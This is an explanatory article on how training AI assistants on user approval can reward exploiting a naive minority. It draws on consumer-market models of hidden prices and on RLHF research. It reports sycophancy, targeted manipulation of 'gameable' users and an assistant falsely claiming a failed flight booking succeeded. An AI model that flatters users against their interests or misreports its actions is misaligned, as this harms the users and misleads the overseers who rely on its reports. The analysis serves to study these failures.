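# When optimizing for average user approval rewards exploiting a naive minority

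## How approval becomes a training signal, and who counts as naive

AI assistants such as ChatGPT are language models, programs that write text in reply to a prompt. Companies train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. Some of these judgments come from paid raters, and others come from users who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. User feedback has a weakness as a training signal because some users approve of answers that harm them.

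Suppose two people ask the same assistant whether to leave a salaried job and put their savings into a friend's restaurant. Neither has seen the restaurant's accounts. The first gives a thumbs-up when the assistant calls the plan brave and a thumbs-down when it asks about the accounts. The second does the reverse. Even if most users resemble the second, training on user ratings won't necessarily produce an assistant that warns people. The result depends on how many users of each kind there are, how strongly each kind reacts, and whether anything in the conversation shows which kind is asking.

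### How feedback trains an assistant

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, or they mark a single answer as good or bad. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that predicts from the prompt and the answer how much people will approve. For comparisons the standard assumption is that each answer *a* has a score *r(a)*, and that a rater prefers *a* to *b* with probability

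exp(*r(a)*) / (exp(*r(a)*) + exp(*r(b)*)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%. The developer adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

The last step changes the assistant's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible answer to each prompt. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually also limit how far the policy moves from a fixed starting point. In the common form of the objective, given in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the policy π maximizes the average of *r* minus β times a measure of the distance between π and the starting policy. A small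 β lets the policy move further to increase reward. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy on the ratings directly, but they also make higher-rated responses more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that users of its Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The team assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a given reply would get a heart. They then trained a larger model using that estimate and separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version that put no weight on them.

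### Paid annotators and users

Paid annotators usually follow written guidelines and judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users judge answers to their own. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally has no information about the annotator who will evaluate it, so any trick it learns must work on annotators on average. But a user's messages reveal a lot about the person who will rate the answer, such as their worries, their opinions and how readily they defer to advice. Meta's reward model received up to ten turns of earlier conversation along with the latest prompt. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who hold their own conversations with the model, since they reveal themselves much as users do.

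The choice of rater also affects how much the ratings favor sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured this in three public collections of human choices between answers. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, and its verdicts matched human labels about 92% of the time. The paper's measure is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

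| Source of the choices | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public site vote between two answers) | +8.6% | +23.4% |
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers pick the more helpful answer) | +10.6% | +3.4% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it falls on claims that deserve agreement, so it is too simple to say that feedback breeds flattery because people like agreement. But the Arena voters, who may just pick the answer they like, are the closest of the three groups to ordinary users giving feedback, and they favored agreement most strongly where the user was in the wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these data, so their results don't establish what an assistant would learn from the ratings.

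Companies still have good reasons to use user feedback. It is free to collect, plentiful, and carries information that a model lacks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took complaints that real users had made mid-conversation and asked two models to revise the faulty answers, with and without showing them the complaints. Including the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are rough, because an automated judge scored the fixes and its scores agreed only weakly with human ones on these real conversations. The same pattern appeared when the researchers planted errors themselves and knew the right answer, and in that test the judge and the humans agreed well.

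OpenAI also says thumbs data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It added this data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

### Approval and welfare

Approval is any signal a user gives about an answer, such as a rating, a reaction or continued use, that training turns into reward. Welfare is how well the answer serves the user by the user's own well-informed judgment. An answer does not fail this standard merely because a doctor or an economist would have chosen differently.

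For much of what people ask, approval and welfare go together. When users ask for code, for example, they can see whether it runs. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Position*, then argue that approval and welfare diverge in relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals, where the answer a person wants to hear is often not the one that serves them best.

One cause is the wish for validation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who got the sycophantic one were more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers as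 better and trusted it more. Nobody could check who had been at fault in these conflicts, but the other two experiments used invented situations based on online posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The shift in conviction was larger in those experiments.

People rate an answer when they read it, but often learn only later what it was worth. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant on the immediate ratings of simulated customers, then tested it on real people who had to find a product that met a set requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the assistant 3.74 out of 5 straight after the conversation, but 2.65 once they learned whether the product met the requirement. The researchers also scored each outcome, giving zero for buying nothing, minus one for a product that failed the requirement, and up to plus one for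 a suitable product at a good price. The average was −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing. A second assistant was trained on ratings that simulated customers gave after seeing an outcome. Its immediate rating, 3.69, was almost the same as that of the assistant that misled people, but its later rating was 3.71 and its average outcome was +0.43.

Developers know about this gap, but it is hard to close. Anderson and colleagues observe that platforms rarely see what happened after a conversation ended. Finding out takes follow-up, and the results are too late and too sparse to guide training as easily as clicks on a feedback button do. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

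Users also rate responses without seeing everything the assistant did. In one scenario that Williams and colleagues built, an assistant tries to book a flight with a software tool and gets an error, but the user sees neither the attempt nor the error. A false report of success then earns more approval than an honest report of failure. Han and colleagues found a related weakness in Meta's heart-predicting model, which was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal.

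### Naive and sophisticated users

An exploitative answer raises a naive user's approval while lowering that user's welfare. A user is naive in a given situation if they approve of such an answer, and sophisticated if they see through it and rate it down. Williams and colleagues call naive users "gameable".

Both words describe a person's position in a situation, not a kind of person. A nurse may spot bad medical advice at once and still give a thumbs-up to a flattering account of her quarrel with her sister. In the booking case nearly everyone is naive, because nobody can see the failed booking. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that the effects of flattery persisted after they controlled for demographics, personality and familiarity with AI. Some traits may still make naivety more common, and an assistant could pick up on them, but a person can be naive without any of them.

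A user can reason perfectly and still be naive. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who reason without error but wrongly believe that the chatbot picks its evidence impartially. The chatbot sometimes offers whatever evidence, true or invented, best supports the opinion the user has just expressed. Over 100 rounds, some of these users became at least 99% certain of something false. This happened to more users as the chatbot gave more sycophantic replies, and to half of them when every reply was sycophantic. The paper also simulates "informed" users, who know that the chatbot may be flattering them and try to work out how much. Fewer of them became certain of something false, but some still did. Knowing that a chatbot may flatter is therefore not enough to make a user sophisticated in the sense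 used here, which requires seeing through the particular answer and rating it lower.

Some people fit neither description. Williams and colleagues mention users who knowingly reward harmful answers to corrupt the training, and the harm may fall on others.

### Different preferences and mistakes

A minority may rate answers differently from everyone else because it wants or needs something different, not because it is mistaken. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine an assistant that helps high school students apply to college and learns from their ratings. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Training therefore makes the assistant mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who depend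 on the grant. Those students are right about their own interests, and the remedy is to give them different answers.

Such cases are common. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort real user complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. Much of the rest reflected taste or circumstance, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan.

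In the restaurant example, suppose ten users in a hundred reward encouragement. If those ten have money to spare, understand the odds and want help getting started, encouragement serves them, but if they have misjudged the risk and will regret the decision within a year, the same encouragement is exploitative. Either way, the ratings are ten thumbs up and ninety down.

Siththaranjan and colleagues state the reason formally. They write the value a rater places on an answer as *u(a, z)*, where *z* is "hidden context", anything that affects the rating but is not an input to the reward model. The chance that *a* beats *b* in the data is then the probability, over all values of *z*, that *u(a, z)* exceeds *u(b, z)*. A rater's income can be part of *z*, and so can a lapse of judgment. Both enter the formula in the same place, so more ratings of the same kind will not separate them. Knowing which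 users are the ten does not show whether they differ in taste or are mistaken. The developer could give them a different answer, but that would be right only in the first case.

Telling the two apart takes information from outside the ratings, such as a fact-check or asking the user again once the outcome is known. Even then, people can disagree, because the same behavior may harm some users and help others. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' posts about ChatGPT's habit of validating people. One writer says they can no longer tell what is real. Another, a mental health professional, defends the validation as healing for people who have been through trauma.

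### The questions that follow

Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which firms profit from hidden prices that naive customers overlook when they choose a product and pay later. Their models help explain when an assistant that treats all users alike can raise its average rating by exploiting a few. The answer may change if the assistant can tell who is naive. Williams and colleagues found that simulated training produced targeted exploitation even when only 2% of users were exploitable. Another question is how training leads to this behavior when nobody designed it. Rival companies might protect naive users by winning them over with better answers, or sophisticated users might protect them by marking bad answers down. We need evidence as well as theory to learn whether either happens, to what extent real assistants show the pattern, and which changes to training or regulation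 would reduce it.

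## How firms profit from customers who overlook part of the price

In *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Gabaix and Laibson asked why competing firms hide prices that they could show at almost no cost. For example, makers of inkjet printers advertise the low price of the machine but not the price of the ink, even though ink costs about ten times as much as the machine over the printer's life. In one survey, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought their printer. Hiding the price of ink works if enough customers don't think about it, but it would fail if all customers were fully rational, because they would assume that a hidden price is high.

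### When every customer is naive

In *Behavioral Industrial Organization*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2018) model two firms that sell similar products and each pay *c* to supply one customer. Each firm sets a visible price *f*, which customers compare, and a hidden price *a*, which customers ignore when they choose but pay once they have bought. The hidden price cannot exceed *a*ₘₐₓ, a limit set by, for example, the law or the point at which customers would walk out. Customers also differ in which firm they prefer for reasons other than price, and *t* measures how strong those preferences are. If *t* is zero, everyone buys from the firm with the lower visible price.

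When the rival's visible price is *f*′, a firm attracts this share of the customers:

1/2 + (*f*′ − *f*) / 2*t*

The firm earns *f* + *a* − *c* on each customer. The hidden price *a* raises earnings per customer but does not appear in the formula for the firm's share of customers. A firm that adds a dollar to *a* therefore gains a dollar per customer and loses no customers, so both firms raise *a* to *a*ₘₐₓ. More competition does not change this, because customers do not compare hidden prices.

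Competition does affect the visible price. A firm that cuts *f* by a cent loses a cent on each customer it already has, but it also wins some customers from its rival, and each new customer will pay the hidden price too. Both firms therefore cut further than they would if there were no hidden price. They stop when the gain from new customers no longer covers the loss on existing ones, which happens when *f* + *a*ₘₐₓ − *c* = *t*. The visible price is then

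*f* = *c* + *t* − *a*ₘₐₓ.

The customer pays this visible price plus *a*ₘₐₓ, a total of *c* + *t*. Customers who understood the whole offer would pay the same total. Heidhues and Kőszegi call this the "safety-in-markets" result. Firms set the hidden price as high as they can, but competition makes them return all the profit from it through a lower visible price.

Gabaix and Laibson give an example with a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Every guest ends up spending $20 on extras such as parking, phone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. If hotels compete hard enough to leave no profit, they advertise the room at $80. The final bill may surprise the guests, but the $100 they pay in total only covers the hotel's cost.

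Customers lose this protection when a firm has no rivals. A monopolist already charges the most that customers will knowingly pay, then collects the hidden price on top of that. If guests think a room is worth $150, a lone hotel charges $150 and then collects another $20 in hidden fees, leaving them $20 worse off than if they had stayed at home.

### When some customers know better

Now suppose that a share *n* of customers are naive and the rest are sophisticated, meaning that they expect the hidden price and avoid it. The firm can't tell them apart. It collects *a*ₘₐₓ only from the naive, so the average customer brings in *n* × *a*ₘₐₓ, and competition takes only that much off the visible price:

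*f* = *c* + *t* − *n* × *a*ₘₐₓ.

Only naive customers pay for the discount that everyone gets. Economists call the resulting gain to sophisticated customers a cross-subsidy. Avoiding the hidden price usually takes some effort, such as finding a café instead of ordering room service. The table applies the formula to the hotel, counting this effort as a $1 cost to each sophisticated guest.

| Share of guests who are naive | Advertised room price | Total paid by a naive guest | Room price plus effort for a sophisticated guest |
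|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $80 | $100 | none present |
| 50% | $90 | $110 | $91 |
| 10% | $98 | $118 | $99 |

A naive guest does worst when few others are naive. When 10% of guests are naive, each one overpays by $18, and the money goes to nine sophisticated guests who each gain only a dollar or so after accounting for their effort. A minority can therefore lose a lot while most customers notice only a slightly cheaper room.

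But this depends on avoidance being easy. In Gabaix and Laibson's own example the effort costs $10, not $1. A hotel with 10% naive guests then earns an average of $2 per guest from extras priced at $20, because the other guests avoid them. If it openly prices the extras at $10, nobody has a reason to avoid them and it earns $10 from every guest. Competition brings the room down to $90, and everyone pays $100. Writing *e* for the cost of the effort, hiding the high price pays only if

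*n* × *a*ₘₐₓ > *e*.

If the hidden price is $20 and avoiding it takes $10 worth of effort, more than half the guests have to be naive. If the effort is only $1, anything above 5% is enough. So a small naive minority is most exposed when the other guests can easily avoid the hidden price.

### Why customers may not get the money back

Competition can return the profit to customers only if firms can keep lowering the visible price, and often they can't. Suppose a bank account costs $50 a year to run and the average customer pays $120 a year in unexpected overdraft charges. Under full competition, the bank would have to pay each customer $70 a year to hold an account. If the price can't go below zero, the bank keeps the $70.

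Heidhues and Kőszegi list several reasons for such price floors. A negative price would attract people who have no use for the product and only want the payment. American law in effect forbids mutual funds from paying a bonus to new investors, although funds earn management fees that many investors overlook. Customers may also suspect a catch when a price is very low and stay away, which discourages firms from cutting further and so protects their profits.

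With a floor on the visible price, firms may also pay to develop new hidden fees when they would not pay to develop product improvements. If rivals can copy an improvement at once, the firm that made it gains no advantage and can't charge more. Rivals will copy a new hidden fee too, but because the visible price is stuck at the floor, every firm earns more per customer, including the inventor.

Some of what customers lose is not gained by anyone else. The hotel's sophisticated guests spend effort avoiding extras that cost nothing to provide, which wastes an average of (1 − *n*) × *e* per guest. Naive customers may also buy things they should not have bought. A guest who values the room at $90 will book it at $80 and end up paying $100, which is also what it cost to supply. Even with all the profit returned to customers, this guest is $10 worse off than if they had stayed at home. In a rough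 calibration, Heidhues and Kőszegi once estimated that such overbuying might account for as much as half of the American credit card market. They acknowledge the economist Michael Grubb's objection that the size of the effect depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to price.

Firms may also change the product itself to collect more from the naive. Casinos serve free alcohol, and lenders offer larger loans than borrowers would choose if they foresaw the interest. A firm that can't tell its customers apart makes these changes for everyone. Let *k*(*a*) be the cost per customer of the changes needed to collect a hidden price *a*. The firm gains *n* × *a* − *k*(*a*) on the average customer, and it stops raising *a* when the next dollar of hidden price adds as much to the cost as it brings in:

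*k*′(*a*) = *n*.

If *k*(*a*) is *a*²/40, for instance, the firm chooses a hidden price of $2 when 10% of customers are naive and $10 when half are. The hidden price now rises with the share of naive customers instead of going straight to its maximum. Sophisticated customers now get a worse product, but in a competitive market they still gain overall from the lower visible price.

### Evidence from consumer markets

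All of this assumes that some customers overlook prices. Alan, Cemalcılar and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Unshrouding* with a large Turkish bank, which sent randomly assigned promotional text messages to 108,000 customers who had not overdrawn their accounts in the previous few months. Some messages offered half off the 60% annual interest rate on overdrafts, while others said only that an overdraft was available. Customers offered the discount were 1.2 percentage points less likely to overdraw than those whose message left out the price, against a baseline of 31%. Mentioning availability alone raised overdrafts by 0.9 points compared with messages about other services. Since a discount normally raises demand or at worst leaves it unchanged, the most natural explanation is that the offer reminded people that overdrafts cost money. The effects were small and faded soon after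 the messages stopped.

Heidhues and Kőszegi also describe a study of Portuguese driving schools, which charge a basic fee for lessons up to the first exam and additional fees to students who fail and retake it. Many students did not know about the additional fees when they enrolled. Where more schools competed, the basic fee was lower but the additional fees were not, as the model predicts.

The cross-subsidy shows up in American credit cards that pay cash back, points or air miles. *Who Pays for Your Rewards?* (Agarwal, Presbitero and colleagues, 2022) uses monthly records of nearly all the country's card accounts to compare reward cards with similar ordinary cards from the same bank, whose holders lived in the same postal area and had about the same credit score and income. It measures the value of the rewards minus interest and fees. Holders with scores below 660 did $5.40 a month worse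 on reward cards than on ordinary ones, while those with scores above 780 did $16 a month better. The paper estimates the total redistribution at about $15 billion a year.

Income does not explain this pattern. People with high incomes and low credit scores lost the most, at $12.80 a month, while people with low incomes and very high scores gained $9.70. The researchers treat the credit score as a sign of financial sophistication, but a low score can also reflect bad luck, so they looked for actual mistakes. Among people with several cards at one bank, those with low scores more often paid down the wrong card first, leaving debt on the one with the highest interest rate. When banks raised the limit on a reward card, all groups spent more than they did after a similar increase on an ordinary card, but only those with high scores raised their repayments to match. These results fit the model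 well, except that shops also pay banks a fee on every purchase, so naive cardholders do not fund all of the rewards.

A change in American law makes it possible to check whether competition had been returning the profit from card fees to customers. From 2010 the CARD Act limited late fees and over-limit fees on consumer credit cards, but not on small-business cards. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, compared the two kinds of card before and after the change, using 160 million accounts at the eight largest banks. Fees fell by about $58 a year on accounts whose holders had credit scores below 660 and by about $8 on the others, a total of $11.9 billion a year nationwide. If banks had been returning the fees through cheaper credit, they would have had to raise interest rates after losing them. The best estimate was that higher interest rates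 offset none of the lost fees. The data were too noisy to exclude a partial offset, but they ruled out one of more than 61%, so banks had evidently been keeping a good part of the money. The study covered only two years after the change, so it can't show whether banks later left the market or adjusted in slower ways.

Firms also appear to aim hidden prices at less educated people. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, analyzed more than 1.3 million credit card offers mailed to American households between 1999 and 2016. Over 90% of the letters listed late fees, penalty interest rates and over-limit fees only on the back pages, usually in small print, whereas rewards and low introductory rates almost always appeared on the front. Households with less education received more offers that combined a low introductory rate with high fees later, and card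 companies hid those fees more thoroughly in the letters. Late fees were 2% lower in offers to people with graduate degrees than in offers to people who had not finished high school, but annual fees, which customers see at once, were 11.7% higher.

These differences are modest, and education is only a rough guide to who will overlook a fee. The differences may also have an innocent explanation, since people short of cash may want a card that lets them pay later. But a bank selling such a card to willing buyers would have no reason to hide its terms. Ru and Schoar also held income and credit score constant, and found that the same bank sometimes sent less educated households an offer that was worse on every term than another of its offers at the time. A later section covers what a firm or an assistant can do once it can recognize naive people.

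### How the model maps onto training

Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that the outcome of this model is the same if firms have no theory of consumer behavior and find the most profitable offer by some other means. This makes the comparison with training reasonable, since training also favors whatever scores well, without any account of why people like it.

| Consumer market | Assistant trained on user approval |
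|---|---|
| Visible price, which customers compare | How helpful an answer appears when the user rates it |
| Hidden price, which customers pay later | Harm that the user overlooks at that point |
| Profit | Approval |
| Firm looking for the most profitable offer | Training that makes higher-scoring answers more likely |
| Naive customer, who ignores the hidden price | Naive user, who approves of an exploitative answer |
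| Sophisticated customer, who avoids the hidden price | Sophisticated user, who rates the answer down |

The comparison between these firms and an assistant trained on user approval is weakest when it comes to returning money to customers. A hotel that collects $20 in extras can take $20 off the room, but an assistant that earns a thumbs-up for calling a risky restaurant plan brave has nothing comparable to give back. The company may make more money from satisfied users and charge a lower subscription, but training on approval does nothing to bring this about, and a cheaper subscription would hardly make up for a user's lost savings. The reassuring benchmark in which naive customers get their money back therefore does not apply to the assistant. The closest market case is the bank that cannot cut its price below zero and so keeps what it collects.

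A hidden price is also income for the firm, whereas harm to a user earns no reward in itself. Training therefore doesn't tend to maximize harm the way firms push up *a*. It favors a harmful answer only when what makes the answer harmful also makes it pleasing or saves the assistant from admitting a failure. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that customers may overestimate a product's quality instead of overlooking part of its price, which is closer to this case. The firm then profits by selling more or by spending less on quality.

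Lenders have a reason to limit how far they exploit borrowers' mistakes, because a borrower who misjudges the cost of a loan may default. Ru and Schoar found that banks sent more offers with hidden fees after states made unemployment benefits more generous, which reduced the risk of default. Training on immediate ratings lacks this check, because users who regret following an assistant's advice rarely go back to change their rating.

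A sophisticated hotel guest skips room service and enjoys the cheap room, so the hotel loses nothing with that guest by overcharging for room service. A sophisticated user who receives a flattering answer from an assistant gets no such bargain and rates it lower, which reduces the reward. In this respect, an assistant that treats everyone alike resembles a firm that has to worsen its product for all customers to profit from a few, and the number of naive customers matters a great deal to such a firm.

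## When exploiting a minority raises the average rating under one policy for all

Suppose the assistant in the restaurant example can't tell its users apart, so it must either warn all of them about the accounts they haven't seen or encourage all of them. Treating naive and sophisticated users alike in this way is a pooled policy, after what economists call pooling. Let approval be the chance of a thumbs-up. Naive users, who are only 2% of all users, approve of the warning 20% of the time and of the encouragement 80% of the time. Sophisticated users approve of the warning 80% of the time and of the encouragement 30% of the time.

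### How the majority protects the minority

Write α for the share of users who are naive, *G* for the approval gained from each naive user when the assistant switches to the exploitative answer, and *L* for the approval lost from each sophisticated user. The switch changes average approval by

α*G* − (1 − α)*L*.

Exploitation therefore pays only if α*G* > (1 − α)*L*, which is the same as

α > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

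In the restaurant example, *G* is 0.6 and *L* is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5/1.1, or about 45%. With 2% naive users, average approval changes by 0.02 × 0.6 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.478, falling from 79% to 31%. Because the majority prefers warnings, training on these ratings would teach the assistant to warn everyone, which would protect the naive users from the encouragement they would have preferred.

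This protection depends on the majority noticing the exploitation and disliking it. At a naive share of 2%, exploitation raises the average rating if a naive user's gain is more than 49 times a sophisticated user's loss. If the encouragement were worded so tactfully that *L* was only 0.01, the threshold would drop to 1.6%, and exploiting a 2% minority would raise the average. In the case of the false flight booking, α is close to one, so almost every user is naive and there is no sophisticated majority to object.

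It also depends on everyone getting the same answer. That is no longer true once the assistant can recognize naive users, a case the next section covers.

### Flattery in small doses

An assistant doesn't have to choose between full encouragement and none. Let *s* be the strength of its flattery, from 0 to 1. Flattery raises each naive user's approval by *ks*, but it also makes the answer less useful to every user, which costs *cs*²/2 in approval. The average changes by

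α*ks* − *cs*²/2.

A little more flattery adds α*k* to the average per unit of strength and costs *cs*. The average is highest where these are equal:

*s* = α*k*/*c*.

Full-strength flattery is now only one of the options, and with *k* = 1.1 and *c* = 1 it has the same effects as before. It raises a naive user's approval by 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6 and lowers a sophisticated user's by 0.5.

| Share of users who are naive | Best strength of flattery | Change in average approval at that strength | Change at full strength |
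|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.022 | +0.0002 | −0.478 |
| 10% | 0.11 | +0.006 | −0.39 |
| 50% | 0.55 | +0.151 | +0.05 |

So everyone is flattered a little, including the sophisticated users who would rather not be. The sophisticated majority still protects naive users by reducing the flattery, but doesn't eliminate it. If the harm to a naive user is proportional to *s*, halving the naive share halves the harm to each of them and cuts the total harm to a quarter. The previous section's firm faced the same trade-off when it had to change its product for all customers, and its hidden price also rose with the share of naive customers.

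A small amount of flattery always raises the average rating in this model because the first small step toward it barely lowers anyone's rating. At *s* = 0.01 and a naive share of 2%, flattery adds 0.00022 to the average through naive users and subtracts 0.00005 across all users. The loss equals the gain only at *s* = 0.044. Assuming that the loss starts this small is reasonable if sophisticated users like the unflattering answer best, since a small change from someone's favorite answer usually makes little difference to them.

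Even slight flattery may not raise the average rating if people object to any trace of it. Suppose each unit of strength lowers every user's approval by an extra amount *d*. The best strength is then (α*k* − *d*)/*c*, so flattery raises the average only if the naive share α is greater than *d*/*k*. With *d* = 0.1, that share would have to exceed 9%. Some exploits also can't be done in small doses, such as lying about whether a booking went through. Telling the lie only occasionally doesn't help either, because if telling it every time lowers average approval, telling it one time in fifty lowers approval by a fiftieth as much.

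A gain can also be too small for a developer to detect. If two versions of an assistant each received a million thumbs ratings, chance alone would typically make their approval rates differ by about 0.0006. That difference would hide the 0.0002 gain from flattery when 2% of users are naive, but not the 0.006 gain when 10% are.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* has a related result about the training step itself. Take prompts in which a user hints at a false belief, and let *p* be the chance that the starting policy agrees with it. If training is gentle, the chance of agreement changes by roughly

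*p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β,

where β is the weight on staying close to the starting policy. Any reward gap in favor of agreement therefore produces some extra agreement, however gentle the training. But a model that almost never agrees to begin with hardly changes, because *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero.

The paper also measured how often such a gap exists. The researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common, and on the rest it made sycophancy less common. The result doesn't show that a naive minority caused the higher scores for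 agreement, since most raters may have liked agreement or the reward models may have been unable to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### When people compare answers instead of rating them

So far the reward has been the average rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a reward model to numerical ratings by least squares recovers this average. Most reward models learn from comparisons instead, and a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not by how much.

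With only two answers to compare, the reward model's fitted probability that one beats the other equals the share of raters who chose it, as *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows. If all users choose the answer they like better, encouragement therefore beats the warning only when more than half of them are naive, whatever the values of *G* and *L*.

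Li and colleagues regard this as a defect. When 2% of users prefer encouragement, the fitted preference is 98 points from what they want and only 2 points from what everyone else wants, and the minority's gap widens as the majority grows. That gap hurts the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, but it protects users who would reward bad advice. An objective that raised the approval of the least satisfied group (an alternative discussed in a later section) would help the students but would lead to encouragement in the restaurant example.

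Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two answers, standard preference learning combines votes by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others it beats on each ballot. For an assistant, an answer's Borda count is the average chance that a user prefers it to another answer. If people compare all pairs equally often and there is enough data, the reward model ranks the answers by this score. The raters' identities are hidden from the reward model, so a naive person's vote counts the same as anyone else's.

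The answer with the most votes can differ from the one with the highest average rating. Suppose 80 sophisticated and 20 naive users each give three answers a rating out of ten and, when comparing two answers, vote for the one they rated higher.

| Answer | Rating by sophisticated users | Rating by naive users | Average rating | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| Encouragement | 6 | 10 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
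| Vague reply | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |

Each naive user gains seven points from encouragement and each sophisticated user loses one, so encouragement has the higher average whenever more than one-eighth of users are naive. Here, a fifth are. The warning still wins under the Borda count, which ignores the size of these differences. More comparisons would not reveal the average. If users split evenly between two answers, the votes are the same whichever half has the much stronger preference.

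But a Borda count can also favor a minority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Three people rank blue first, red second and green last, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue last. Red scores 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although most people prefer blue. This happens because the minority ranks blue last, while the majority still ranks red second.

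The same thing can happen with flattery. Suppose there are *m* answers, sophisticated users rank the warning first and encouragement second, and naive users rank encouragement first and the warning last. Measured in places, *G* is *m* − 1 and *L* is 1, so the threshold for the naive share is 1/*m*. With ten answers, a naive share of just over 10% is enough, but a 2% minority would need more than 50 answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) observes that the Borda count favors consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement. A mildly flattering answer that most people rank second is such a candidate.

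People also choose with some randomness, and they choose more consistently when they feel strongly. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that strength of feeling then has a limited influence on the votes, because the probability of choosing an answer can't exceed 100%. In one of their constructions, a small group values a single answer at 1 and the rest at 0, while the majority slightly prefers the rest. If a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 99% of the time, the votes can tie even though the small group's answer is worth 2.5 times as much on average. Comparisons therefore tend to give too little weight to a minority with strong preferences.

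The exception depends on which answers people compare. In an example adapted from another construction in the same paper, 10% of users are naive and value only encouragement. The others value an expert's answer at 1, the warning at 0.2 and encouragement at 0. The warning beats encouragement in 66% of direct comparisons. But the warning beats the expert's answer only 6.6% of the time, while encouragement beats it 10.5% of the time, mostly because of the naive users. If the expert's answer appears in the data nine times as often as each of the others, comparisons with it outweigh the direct ones, and the reward model scores encouragement above the warning.

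That would do no harm if the assistant could learn to write like the expert. But if the starting policy almost never produces such an answer and training must stay close to that policy, the choice is effectively between the warning and encouragement, and training leads the assistant to encourage. This outcome requires a large mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the assistant can give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly the standard method can fail without such a mismatch.

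### Who rates, and what silence means

Users choose whether to rate, so the share of ratings that come from naive users can differ from their share of the population. If a naive user leaves *R* ratings for every one left by a sophisticated user, exploitation pays when

α*RG* > (1 − α)*L*.

With the restaurant numbers and a naive share of 2%, *R* would have to be about 41. Such a large difference seems unlikely for ordinary thumbs ratings.

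Selective rating is more dangerous when users can only express approval. In Meta's data on "Love" reactions, a reply without a heart counts as zero, whether the user hated it or just didn't react. Since hearts are rare, a disappointed majority can barely lower the average. Suppose all users give hearts to one in a thousand honest replies, while naive users give them to one in ten flattering replies and sophisticated users give them to none. Then *L* is 0.001, *G* is 0.099 and the threshold is 1%. If 2% of users were naive, flattering everyone would double the overall rate of hearts, from 0.1% to 0.2%, even if the other 98% disliked every reply.

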